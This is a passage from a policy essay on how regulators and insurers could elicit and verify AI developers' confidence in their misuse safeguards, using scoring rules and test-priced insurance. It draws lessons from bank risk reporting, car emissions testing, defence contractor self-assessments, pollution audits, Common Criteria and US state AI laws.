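where *s* is 1 if the safeguards hold and 0 if they fail. With a stake of 1, the value rises by 35% after a hold and falls by 65% after a failure, so a provider exactly at the threshold breaks even on average. The stake that makes the licence grow fastest in the long run is (*p* − 0.65)/(0.65 × 0.35), or zero if that is negative. A provider following this rule would stake about 1.32 on biology, 0.66 on chemistry, and nothing on cyber or explosives, so its stake reveals its belief whenever that belief is above the threshold. The regulator caps the licence's final value, and the scheme needs enough tests for the growth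 to show.

### Why "pass in every area" fails

Singh and colleagues' main theorem is that a menu can keep out every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one if and only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a closed convex set. An evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test result for a system. The set is convex if every mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. It is closed if it includes its boundary, so a system exactly at the threshold counts as non-compliant.

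Convexity matters because a mixture's expected earnings are the average of its parts' expected earnings. If a menu deters two systems because no licence is worth more than the fee to either, it also deters a mixture of them.

The converse uses a standard result from geometry. If the non-compliant set is closed and convex, a flat boundary can separate it from any single compliant distribution. The regulator can turn that boundary into a licence that is worth at most the fee to every non-compliant provider and more than the fee to a provider with that compliant distribution. The menu contains one such licence for each compliant distribution.

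A rule that requires a pass in every area doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a provider needs a chance above 0.65 of holding in each of two areas, biology and cyber. One system has chances of 0.9 and 0.5, and another has 0.5 and 0.9, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random has a chance of 0.7 in both areas and passes, without improving either system. Any licence worth more than its fee to that provider would also be worth more than its fee to a provider using at least one of the failing systems alone.

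The mixture doesn't protect much in practice either, because an attacker who can resend a request will soon reach whichever system is weaker in that area.

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, a provider mixed three prohibited distributions in equal parts. It got a profitable licence from a regulator that tested only against each distribution separately, but not from one that also tested against every mixture of them.

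One remedy is to treat all mixtures of non-compliant systems as non-compliant. In the example with two areas, this means requiring a chance above 0.65 that *both* safeguards hold. The regulator can enforce this by charging $65 million for a licence that is worth $100 million only if both hold. But this excludes some good systems. If each safeguard has an independent 0.8 chance of holding, the chance that both hold is only 0.64.

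Another remedy is to apply the threshold to a weighted average, which always gives a convex set. That would let in the hypothetical defender, whose average is 0.6625 even though its explosives safeguards are at 0.30. Selling a separate licence for each area would probably be better for security, if developers can make their models refuse all requests in unlicensed areas.

### When the stake is too small, or too frightening

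All these contracts assume that the developer can pay what it might lose. Suppose a start-up picks the bold contract but has only *L* to lose, where *L* is less than 6. The contract then beats the cautious one whenever

*p* > (1 + *L*)/(3 + *L*).

The threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.60 when *L* is 2, and to 0.50 when *L* is 1. A deposit paid in advance fixes this for modest sums.

No company could deposit enough to cover a catastrophe. If an accident would cost $1 trillion and the developer has $100 billion, the developer has no financial reason to care about the other $900 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists this problem as one of three main reasons frontier AI firms invest too little in safety. An article in Lawfare proposes "shared residual liability", under which other frontier developers would help pay for damage that the responsible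 firm couldn't cover. Each developer would then have a reason to examine its competitors' safeguards closely.

Tying the contract to a test instead of an actual catastrophe means the stake has to exceed only what the developer could gain by overclaiming, rather than all the harm a weak safeguard could do.

For a rich company, though, choosing the bold contract can also bring in a lot of extra business. If that business is worth *V*, the threshold becomes (7 − *V*)/9. When *V* is 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, so the hypothetical defender would choose the bold contract for cyber too. When *V* is 7 or more, every defender chooses the bold contract and we would learn nothing from the choice. A bond of a few million dollars would therefore be weak evidence of a provider's confidence in a launch worth a billion. The entry fee has the same weakness, because a fee that deters one provider may be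 trivial for another with ten times the market.

A risk-averse defender may turn down the bold contract even when its safeguards are strong. The one described earlier, which values a payment of *x* at 1 − e^(−*x*), would accept the contract only if it believed its safeguards had a 99.9% chance of holding. If the evaluator cut all the payments to a tenth, that threshold would fall to about 85%. The evaluator therefore needs to set small stakes for cautious companies and large stakes for rich ones, but it may not know which kind it faces.

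The parties also have to agree on what counts as a break. With a cut-off like FAR.AI's, a couple of percentage points in a jailbreak's success rate can decide whether the safeguards held. Under the bold contract, that difference is worth 9 to the defender, who will probably dispute a close result. The contract should name the requests, the success threshold and the judge in advance. A payment that falls gradually as more requests succeed would give the parties less reason to dispute small differences.

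Even the number of breaks can be disputed. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that billions of dollars of insurance money depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. A similar question would arise over whether ten jailbreaks that use the same trick count as one break or ten.

### Insurance priced on test results

Insurance can sort developers much as the two contracts do. Suppose a failure would cost a developer 100. One policy covers the full loss for a premium of 30, and another has a premium of 12 but leaves the developer to pay the first 60. A developer that gives its safeguards a probability *p* of holding expects to pay 12 + 60(1 − *p*) under the second policy, so that policy is cheaper only if *p* is above 0.70. Choosing the large deductible therefore shows confidence. It also keeps some of the cost of a failure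 with the developer, which full cover would remove.

At least one company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance tied to tests. It launched in July 2025 with a standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, and liability cover. AIUC said in its launch statement that the cost and availability of cover depend directly on the audit results (Insurance Journal, 2025). The auditors try to make an agent fail, invent facts, leak data or act dangerously, according to Fortune (2025).

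In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with an active insurance policy for such agents based on AIUC's certification. Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The announcement gives neither the test scores nor the premium, so outsiders can't tell how much a weaker result would have cost. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests and sells the insurance, so it could gain customers by certifying generously, although claims on bad agents would then cost it money.

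Trout, who works at AIUC, and colleagues set out how pricing could work. In simplified form, their premium is

(severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin).

Red teaming helps insurers estimate how severe a failure could be, and tests under normal conditions help them estimate how often failures happen. Suppose a failure would cost $1 million and has a 2% chance of happening in a year. If profit makes up 20% of the premium and there are no other adjustments, the premium is $25,000, and safeguards that halve the chance of failure also halve the premium. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports. They prefer tests and audits to questionnaires, which policyholders often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose.

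Without such tests, insurers face adverse selection. If every developer pays the same premium, those with strong safeguards are overcharged and may decline cover, which leaves the insurer with developers whose safeguards are weak. Buying insurance would then signal weak safeguards, the opposite of what a warranty signals.

Some evidence suggests that people with money at stake estimate rare risks better. According to Trout and colleagues, early nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident in 400 years of reactor operation, and a later study found that estimate to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated one in 20,000 years. This is a single case, and those insurers had longer to learn about their technology than AI insurers will.

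For now, AI insurance provides little evidence about safeguards against weapons misuse. Trout and colleagues report that dedicated AI policies cover at most $50 million, for losses from problems such as invented facts and leaked data. They advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by faults in the underlying model, because one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. Many insurers are avoiding AI risk altogether. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

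*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that even a crude premium would make developers face catastrophic costs that they now tend to play down. Such a premium might lead a developer to release less, but it gives the developer little reason to improve a particular safeguard, because the price wouldn't reflect the improvement.

For the largest losses, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money as collateral and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, some or all of the collateral would go towards the damage. Because the collateral is set aside in advance, it would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence.

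But the money at risk belongs to the investors, so the bond's price would mainly reflect their beliefs rather than the developer's knowledge. Trout and colleagues point out that investors know far less than the developer and would still need a costly assessment of the risk. A developer could make its confidence more believable by buying some of the riskiest part of the bond itself, much as a bank could back a forecast of its maximum loss by agreeing to pay a penalty if its losses exceed the forecast.

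## What happened when banks, carmakers and defence contractors reported their own results?

The contracts and scoring rules described so far have almost no track record in AI, but banks, carmakers and defence contractors have reported figures about themselves for decades. They stood to gain or lose money depending on those figures, and in each industry someone later compared the reported figures with measured ones.

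### Banks that forecast their own losses

Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the international Basel rules from 1996, a large bank can use its own model to work out how much capital its trading business needs. The model estimates the bank's value-at-risk, a loss the bank expects to exceed only 1% of the time. As the Chicago Fed explained that year, the bank estimates this loss over ten days, and regulators set the capital requirement at three or more times the estimate. A bank that declares less risk can therefore hold less capital.

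Under a US version of the rule proposed by the OCC, a federal bank regulator, each bank checks its daily estimates against its daily results over the previous 250 trading days. It counts the breaches, meaning the days on which it lost more than its estimate. A bank with accurate estimates should average 2.5 breaches over that period. The Basel rules kept the multiplier at 3 for up to four breaches and raised it to 3.4 for five, then in steps to 4 for ten or more.

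Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is 100 and its daily results follow a bell curve.

| Declared value-at-risk | Expected breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3 | 300 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 3 to 3.4 | 270 to 306 |
| 75 | 10 | 4 | 300 |
| 50 | 31 | 4 | 200 |

A bank that declares half its true risk gets the highest multiplier and still needs a third less capital than an honest bank. Regulators can reject a model that performs this badly, so the bank probably couldn't do this for long. A bank that understates its risk by 10% is much harder to catch. It has a slightly better than even chance of staying at four breaches or fewer, while an honest bank has about an 11% chance of five or more. Understating risk also saves capital immediately, whereas breaches take months to accumulate.

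Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, looked for signs that banks respond to this incentive. They found that banks had substantially more breaches in the quarter after their equity capital fell, as one would expect if banks understate their risk when capital is scarce. In their first draft, from 2014, they reported three times as many breaches after a one-standard-deviation fall in equity, but that figure isn't in the published abstract.

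Part of this could happen without anyone deliberately underreporting risk, because turbulent markets can both reduce a bank's equity and make last month's risk model too optimistic. Begley and colleagues therefore also examined a step in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. The results supported the view that banks underreport to save capital. Sizova later found evidence of underreporting in a larger data set.

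Underreporting was especially common at banks with large trading operations and when risk across the financial system was high. The World Economic Forum's summary of the research, *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), concludes that banks' own risk figures are least informative when accurate figures matter most.

Banks could also influence the results that regulators compared with the banks' risk estimates. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks checked their models against profits that included fees and commissions, which value-at-risk isn't supposed to cover. Including this income can make a bad model look acceptable. If a bank declares a value-at-risk of 10, loses 11 on its trades and earns 2 in fees, it records a loss of 9 and no breach.

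Later Basel rules tell banks to leave out fees and commissions when they compare trading results with their models' risk estimates. The rules also limit how much capital a bank can save by using a bad model. BIS's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* includes a standardised calculation in which regulators set the risk weights and correlations. A trading desk must switch to that calculation if its losses exceed its own estimates too often.

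### Letting the bank name its own limit

In a 1995 notice in the Federal Register, the Federal Reserve asked for comments on a very different approach, called "pre-commitment". A bank would name the most it expected to lose on trading over a fixed period, hold that much capital, and pay a penalty if it lost more. *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) analyses how banks would respond.

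The attraction is that regulators wouldn't have to inspect the bank's model. Suppose each dollar of capital costs the bank 2 cents a quarter, and the penalty is $2 for each dollar of loss above the declared maximum. Raising the declared maximum by a dollar costs 2 cents for certain and saves $2 if the bank exceeds it. The bank therefore keeps raising the maximum until

2 × (chance of exceeding it) = 0.02,

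which means a 1% chance of exceeding it. If the bank's quarterly results follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $10 million, it declares about $23.3 million. The penalty works as a proper scoring rule for a loss limit instead of a probability. It also gives the bank a reason to cut its positions when its losses approach the limit.

One objection is that the right penalty differs between banks. If capital costs another bank 4 cents a quarter, the same penalty leads it to accept a 2% chance of exceeding its limit, so it declares only $20.5 million for the same trades. To get both banks to meet the 1% standard, a regulator has to know what capital costs each of them. Similarly, a regulator of AI developers would have to know what a release is worth to the developer.

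A more serious objection is that a bank close to failure may be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the penalty in full. Suppose a bank with $25 million of equity declares a maximum loss of $10 million and then loses $20 million. It owes a penalty of $20 million but has only $5 million left. Depositors also have little reason to withdraw their money, because deposit insurance protects them, and in Kupiec and O'Brien's model the price of that insurance doesn't depend on the bank's risk. The penalty therefore has the least effect on banks with little equity, and Begley and colleagues found that these banks underreport more.

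Timing is also a problem, because the regulator learns that a declaration was too low only after the bank has lost a lot of money, when a fine could make matters worse. The Federal Reserve never adopted pre-commitment, and US banks moved to the internal-model rules instead.

### Hyundai and Kia's favourable tests

Carmakers in the United States run most of their own emissions tests. To sell a car, a company needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its application must state the car's "road load force", the total resistance the car meets when driving on a level road. A laboratory programs this figure into rollers, and technicians measure the car's emissions as it runs on them. If the figure is too low, the car meets less resistance in the test, burns less fuel and seems cleaner than it is.

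To measure road load, a driver takes the car to high speed on an outdoor track and lets it coast in neutral while instruments record how quickly it slows. EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) describes how the two companies appear to have obtained low figures:

- They tested only in a temperature range in which their cars coasted farther.
- They prepared the tyres for the best results.
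- They picked favourable results from a large number of tests instead of taking the average.
- In some cases they relied mainly on runs with a tailwind.

The companies chose each of these test conditions themselves, and each produced a genuine measurement. They had a strong reason to make these choices. A carmaker whose fleet beats the greenhouse gas standard earns one credit for every tonne of emissions it saves over the cars' lifetimes, and can sell the credits to rivals. Better fuel economy also helps to sell cars.

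The EPA found the problem in 2012, when it ran its own coasting tests on production cars from many manufacturers. Nearly 1.2 million Hyundai and Kia cars had a higher road load than the companies had certified. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*, the companies had overstated fuel economy by one to six miles per gallon. They had understated lifetime emissions by about 4.75 million tonnes, or about four tonnes per car.

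The companies gave up 4.75 million credits, worth more than $200 million, and paid a $100 million penalty, then the largest in Clean Air Act history. But a company that stood to gain $200 million, and would lose that gain and pay another $100 million if caught, would still come out ahead on average unless its chance of being caught was above two in three. This calculation leaves out reimbursements to customers, damage to the companies' reputations and about $50 million in corrective work.

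The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Decree* (2014) records that Hyundai and Kia denied the violations. It required them to give EPA the raw test data behind their road load figures for the 2015 and 2016 model years, so EPA could see which runs they had left out. They had to reorganise the group that certified their cars, and to audit their own fleets until that was done. The audit team had to be independent of the original testers and couldn't see the original data, which made it harder to steer the new tests towards the old results.

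### When a worse figure pays

A few years later, European regulators found carmakers reporting emissions that were too high. The EU was replacing its old laboratory test, NEDC, with a more realistic one, WLTP. Its 2021 target for new cars, 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, was based on the old test. The European Commission then proposed cuts of 15% by 2025 and 30% by 2030, measured from each carmaker's 2021 emissions on the new test. The Oeko-Institute's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* points out that this unintentionally gave carmakers a huge incentive to start from a high 2021 figure.

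Suppose a carmaker's cars really emit 120 grams per kilometre on the new test. A 15% cut by 2025 would bring them down to 102 grams. If the carmaker instead declares 4.5% more, or 125.4 grams, its 2025 target rises to 106.6 grams, which it can meet by cutting real emissions by only 11%. The real cut needed to meet its 2030 target also falls, from 30% to 27%.

The 4.5% figure comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which looked at 114 sets of test data. According to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, the values manufacturers declared on the new test averaged 4.5% above the measured ones, whereas on the old test they were typically about 4% below. The old rules accepted a declared value up to 4% below the measured one, so carmakers had apparently been using almost the whole allowance.

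The industry declared too little on one test and too much on the other, in each case in the direction its incentives favoured. A carmaker might honestly declare a little more than it measures, to allow for differences between one car and the next, but that doesn't explain why the direction changed between tests. The Joint Research Centre also found some evidence that manufacturers set up their cars differently for the two tests. The campaign group Transport & Environment, which obtained the Commission's paper, lists depleted batteries and adjusted gear-shift patterns among the methods. Both make a car burn more fuel. Manufacturers denied any trickery.

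The approval process did include an officially supervised measurement, but it mainly guarded against declared values that were too low, because until then carmakers had little reason to declare high ones. The EU responded by calculating the starting point from measured values instead of declared ones. According to the European Commission, national authorities now also have to test cars already on the road to verify their official values, and new cars registered since 2021 carry devices that record how much fuel they use.

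These devices revealed another gap, between cars' emissions on the road and in the official test. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports Commission figures showing that petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted 23.7% more on the road than in the test, and diesel cars 18.1% more. Carmakers didn't necessarily misreport their results, since a laboratory test can be accurate and still differ from ordinary driving.

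An AI evaluator could create the same incentive to look bad. Suppose a regulator tells the hypothetical defender to halve the chance that its explosives safeguards fail, from whatever figure it declares this year. The defender believes that chance is 0.70, so an honest declaration gives it a target of 0.35. If it declares 0.80, it only has to reach 0.40. A fixed target, or a starting point measured by the evaluator, would remove this incentive.

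### A score of 104 that should have been −142

US defence contractors that handle sensitive government information must meet the 110 security requirements in a standard called NIST SP 800-171. Each contractor scores itself and submits the result to the Defense Department. The score starts at 110 and drops by one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on how serious the gap is. The lowest possible score is −203. A contractor that reports a low score risks losing work, and in most cases nobody else checks.

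MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, submitted a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company had in effect reported that it was 6 points short of a perfect score, when it was short by 252 out of a possible 313. It didn't correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. MORSECORP admitted these facts when it settled in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

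In January 2021 the company may have known that 104 was wrong, or it may have honestly misunderstood the requirements. The admitted facts don't settle which. But from July 2022 it had an expert's figure of −142 and still left 104 in the government's system for nearly a year. According to Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), this was the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one.

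The government learned of the problem from a whistleblower, not a routine check. Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies the whistleblower as MORSECORP's head of security, who sued under a law that lets private individuals bring fraud claims on the government's behalf. The whistleblower received $851,000 of the settlement. A single case can't show how common such scores are, and a case that reaches court is probably worse than most.

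### The move to outside assessors, and the pause

The Defense Department had already announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification in 2020, a programme to replace many of these self-assessments. According to SecurityWeek's account of the planned phases, contractors had to complete self-assessments under the new rules from November 2025, and many of them would have needed a certificate from an approved private assessor from 10 November 2026. Companies with the most sensitive work would eventually have faced government assessors every three years.

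The department, now called the War Department, suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, before it took effect, and set up a task force to review the whole programme. Its main reasons were that the costs were driving small businesses away from defence work and that there weren't enough assessors to evaluate everyone by November (War Department, 2026). The Small Business Administration had estimated that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800 (Troutman, 2026).

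Officials also told contracting staff to remove the outside assessments from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next opportunity (Byte Back, 2026). The security requirements themselves still apply. For now, the department relies on self-assessments and some evaluations by government staff, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comment, and over half supported the pause. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time.

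In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026), but the second phase remained suspended. More than six years after the department announced the programme, most contractors still grade themselves. A government that wants outside tests of AI safeguards could face the same shortage of assessors, although it would have far fewer companies to test.

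### How far the comparison with AI goes

Declared confidence in an AI safeguard differs from the other declared figures in how often results arrive, whether anyone would notice a failure, and whether someone is trying to cause one.

| | Bank's trading risk | Car's emissions | Contractor's security score | AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often results arrive | About 250 a year | Whenever someone repeats the test | Once every few years | A few tests per release |
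| Would a failure in use come to light? | Yes, as a loss in the accounts | Yes, if someone measures it | Often not | Often not |
| Is someone trying to cause a failure? | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes |

The number of results makes the biggest practical difference. Suppose a bank's losses exceed its declared limit on 4% of days instead of 1%. It then has about a 97% chance of five or more breaches in a year, compared with 11% for an honest bank, so the regulator can usually tell them apart. Suppose a defender declares 0.95 for each of four safeguards when the true figure is 0.80, which also makes failure four times as likely as declared. With two releases a year, the evaluator gets eight results a year. If it investigates any defender with two or more failures in a year, and the results are independent, it catches this defender only about half the time and also investigates about 6% of honest defenders.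 Many years of results would help, but the defender's models and safeguards would have changed by then.

An evaluator could get more results by testing smaller claims. The defender could declare that no more than 1% of randomly assembled attacks will succeed, instead of declaring the chance that a red team finds a universal jailbreak. An automated test can run 250 such attacks quickly, which gives the evaluator as many results as a bank regulator gets in a year. But similar attacks tend to succeed or fail together, so 250 of them provide less evidence than 250 independent results would. A safeguard can also stop 99% of random attacks and still fail against one skilled attacker.

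Failures in real use are harder to count because someone who gets dangerous instructions out of a model has strong reasons to keep quiet, whereas a trading loss shows up in the bank's accounts the same day. If attackers break a safeguard ten times in a year and each break has an independent 10% chance of coming to light, there is about a 35% chance that none will. A clean record after release is therefore much weaker evidence about a safeguard than a year without breaches is about a bank's risk model.

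A car's road load also stays roughly the same between tests, whereas a safeguard can become weaker without being changed, because attackers find new methods. A defender's declaration of 0.95 may have been right in January and wrong by June. A company could easily repeat the later fault in the MORSECORP case if it learns about a serious weakness and leaves its old declaration in place. An evaluator could require developers to correct a declaration within a set number of days of learning that it is wrong, but it would probably depend on employees to report companies that don't.

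The evidence on incentives carries over to AI more easily, because it concerns what companies do when they know more than their regulator and have money at stake. An AI developer that is short of cash or behind a rival may be tempted to overclaim in the same way as a bank short of capital. If so, evaluators should be most careful with declarations a developer makes under pressure to launch.

The requirement to hand over raw test data could also work for AI. A developer that had to submit the result of every red-team test, including the ones its system failed, couldn't report only the best of five results. The car audits' rule against seeing the original results suits a second team that repeats a measurement, but not a red team looking for new weaknesses.

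## Who should set the scope and choose the auditor?

A government can require outside audits so that companies don't grade themselves. But a company that still hires the auditor or writes the standard keeps much of its control.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required third-party audits of heavily polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

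Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years. They randomly picked about half of the factories and made four changes there:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
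- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also repeated readings at some of the other factories and found that the ordinary audits were very inaccurate. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking the required samples, so some auditors probably never took them.

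Across all pollutants, auditors at the ordinary factories falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued. Under the new arrangement, 39% of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

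The factories with the new audits also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

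The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat readings alone would have little effect, for example, if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

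The audit condition from earlier shows why it matters who chooses the auditor. Suppose an auditor expects to lose $1 million of future work if it reports that the hypothetical defender's explosives safeguards failed. If someone rechecks one audit in five, and a recheck exposes half of false reports, honesty pays only if exposure would cost the auditor more than $10 million. If the defender can't choose its auditor, the auditor loses no future work by reporting honestly, so a far smaller penalty is enough unless the defender offers a bribe.

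Credit ratings provide similar evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

AI audits would be harder to recheck than pollution readings. Two competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but a second red team may find a jailbreak that an honest first team missed. If an honest team finds 88% of holes, a recheck will show a miss about one time in eight. The evaluator would have to look for patterns. For example, an honest auditor would miss four of ten holes only about 2% of the time. With a handful of developers, collecting ten such cases could take years.

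Also, few organisations can test frontier models well, whereas 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's first year. Even with only three AI auditors, choosing one at random would stop a developer from rewarding leniency with another audit, but the developer could still offer the auditor other paid work.

Someone also has to fund the central pool. In Gujarat, research money paid for it. New York's new AI law charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, and a similar levy could pay for auditors.

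### When the vendor writes the claims

In Gujarat, the regulator decided which pollutants auditors measured and how much of each was legal. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, originally left much more to the vendor. The vendor writes a "security target", which specifies the version and configuration of the product that the certificate will cover, the threats the product should resist, the assumptions made about its surroundings and the security functions it provides. The vendor hires a licensed laboratory to check the product against this document, and a government body oversees the laboratory.

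The vendor could also pick one of seven assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly the laboratory examines the claims, not how much the claims cover. Under such a scheme, the hypothetical defender could write a target that covers only biology, pay for a very thorough examination and advertise a high assurance level.

The assumptions matter as much as the list of functions. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, under requirements that assumed its users were well managed and not hostile. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that buyers could learn very little from this about a computer connected to the internet. The certificate was accurate, but few of those buyers wanted to know how secure the system was under those assumptions.

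From about 2009 the US scheme, which the National Security Agency runs, moved away from targets that vendors wrote from scratch. It now accepts only products that meet an approved "protection profile", a set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or mobile phones. Officials had found that evaluations took too long and that results from different laboratories were hard to compare. The newer profiles specify the tests a laboratory must run, and vendors no longer choose a level. In 2014 the countries that recognise each other's certificates agreed on a similar change. Outside the shared profiles, they now only have to accept each other's certificates up to level 2.

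A shared profile prevents a vendor from leaving out whatever its product does badly, but the profile's own requirements may be inadequate. The requirements behind the Windows certificate also came from a shared profile, which the National Security Agency had written. Profiles also take time to write, so a new type of product may not have one, and a product that exceeds its profile gets no extra credit.

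A profile for AI safeguards could specify the areas covered, the attacker's skill, the hours of testing and the success criterion. The UK institute's evaluation steps are closer to the old system, because the developer writes its own requirements.

### What AI laws let developers write for themselves

Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and each mainly holds developers to a document they write themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they approach ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, safeguards and the use of outside assessors.

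The law lists the topics a developer must cover but leaves the content to the developer. For example, the developer must describe its thresholds but can decide where they lie. It must also say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, though the law seems to accept "not at all" as an answer. If the developer makes a major change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

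The definition of risk also limits what a framework must cover. A "catastrophic risk" has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The definition doesn't mention conventional explosives, so the hypothetical defender could leave its weakest area out of its framework. It also might not have to cover a model that only helps a human hacker.

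New York's RAISE Act copies most of this, including the definition of risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires slightly more, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. The act also creates an office that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could require more specific frameworks without passing another law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Senate's published text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

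Neither law requires an audit. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, requires similar frameworks and, from 2028, an independent audit every year. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar apart from these audits. The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any major deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

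The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent a bonus for a clean report, but they don't prevent the developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor the next year. The audit provisions don't limit how long an auditor can serve the same company or require anyone to recheck a sample of audits. Gujarat's old rules also lacked rechecks, and they failed even though they limited an auditor's time with each factory.

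The audit also covers compliance rather than the strength of the safeguards. A developer that promises a two-hour test and runs it has complied, even if a five-hour test would have broken its safeguards. An auditor might look further, because the act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and its management, but the audit provisions don't require the auditor to attack the safeguards.

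Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing is voluntary and they can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories create, implement and update their own framework, but the code names four risks that all of them must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, which may or may not include explosives.

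According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code also requires qualified independent evaluators to assess each model, with access to versions that have the fewest safeguards. A developer is exempt if the model is already proven to be as safe as a comparable one, or if the developer can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could benefit a developer that offers evaluators low fees and short deadlines, unless regulators look closely at what "reasonable" means.

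| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who picks the auditor | Who rechecks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary audits | Regulator | Factory | No routine recheck |
| Gujarat, experiment | Regulator | Random draw | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Common Criteria, vendor's own target | Vendor | Vendor, from licensed laboratories | Government body |
| Common Criteria, shared profile | Authors of the profile | Vendor, from licensed laboratories | Government body |
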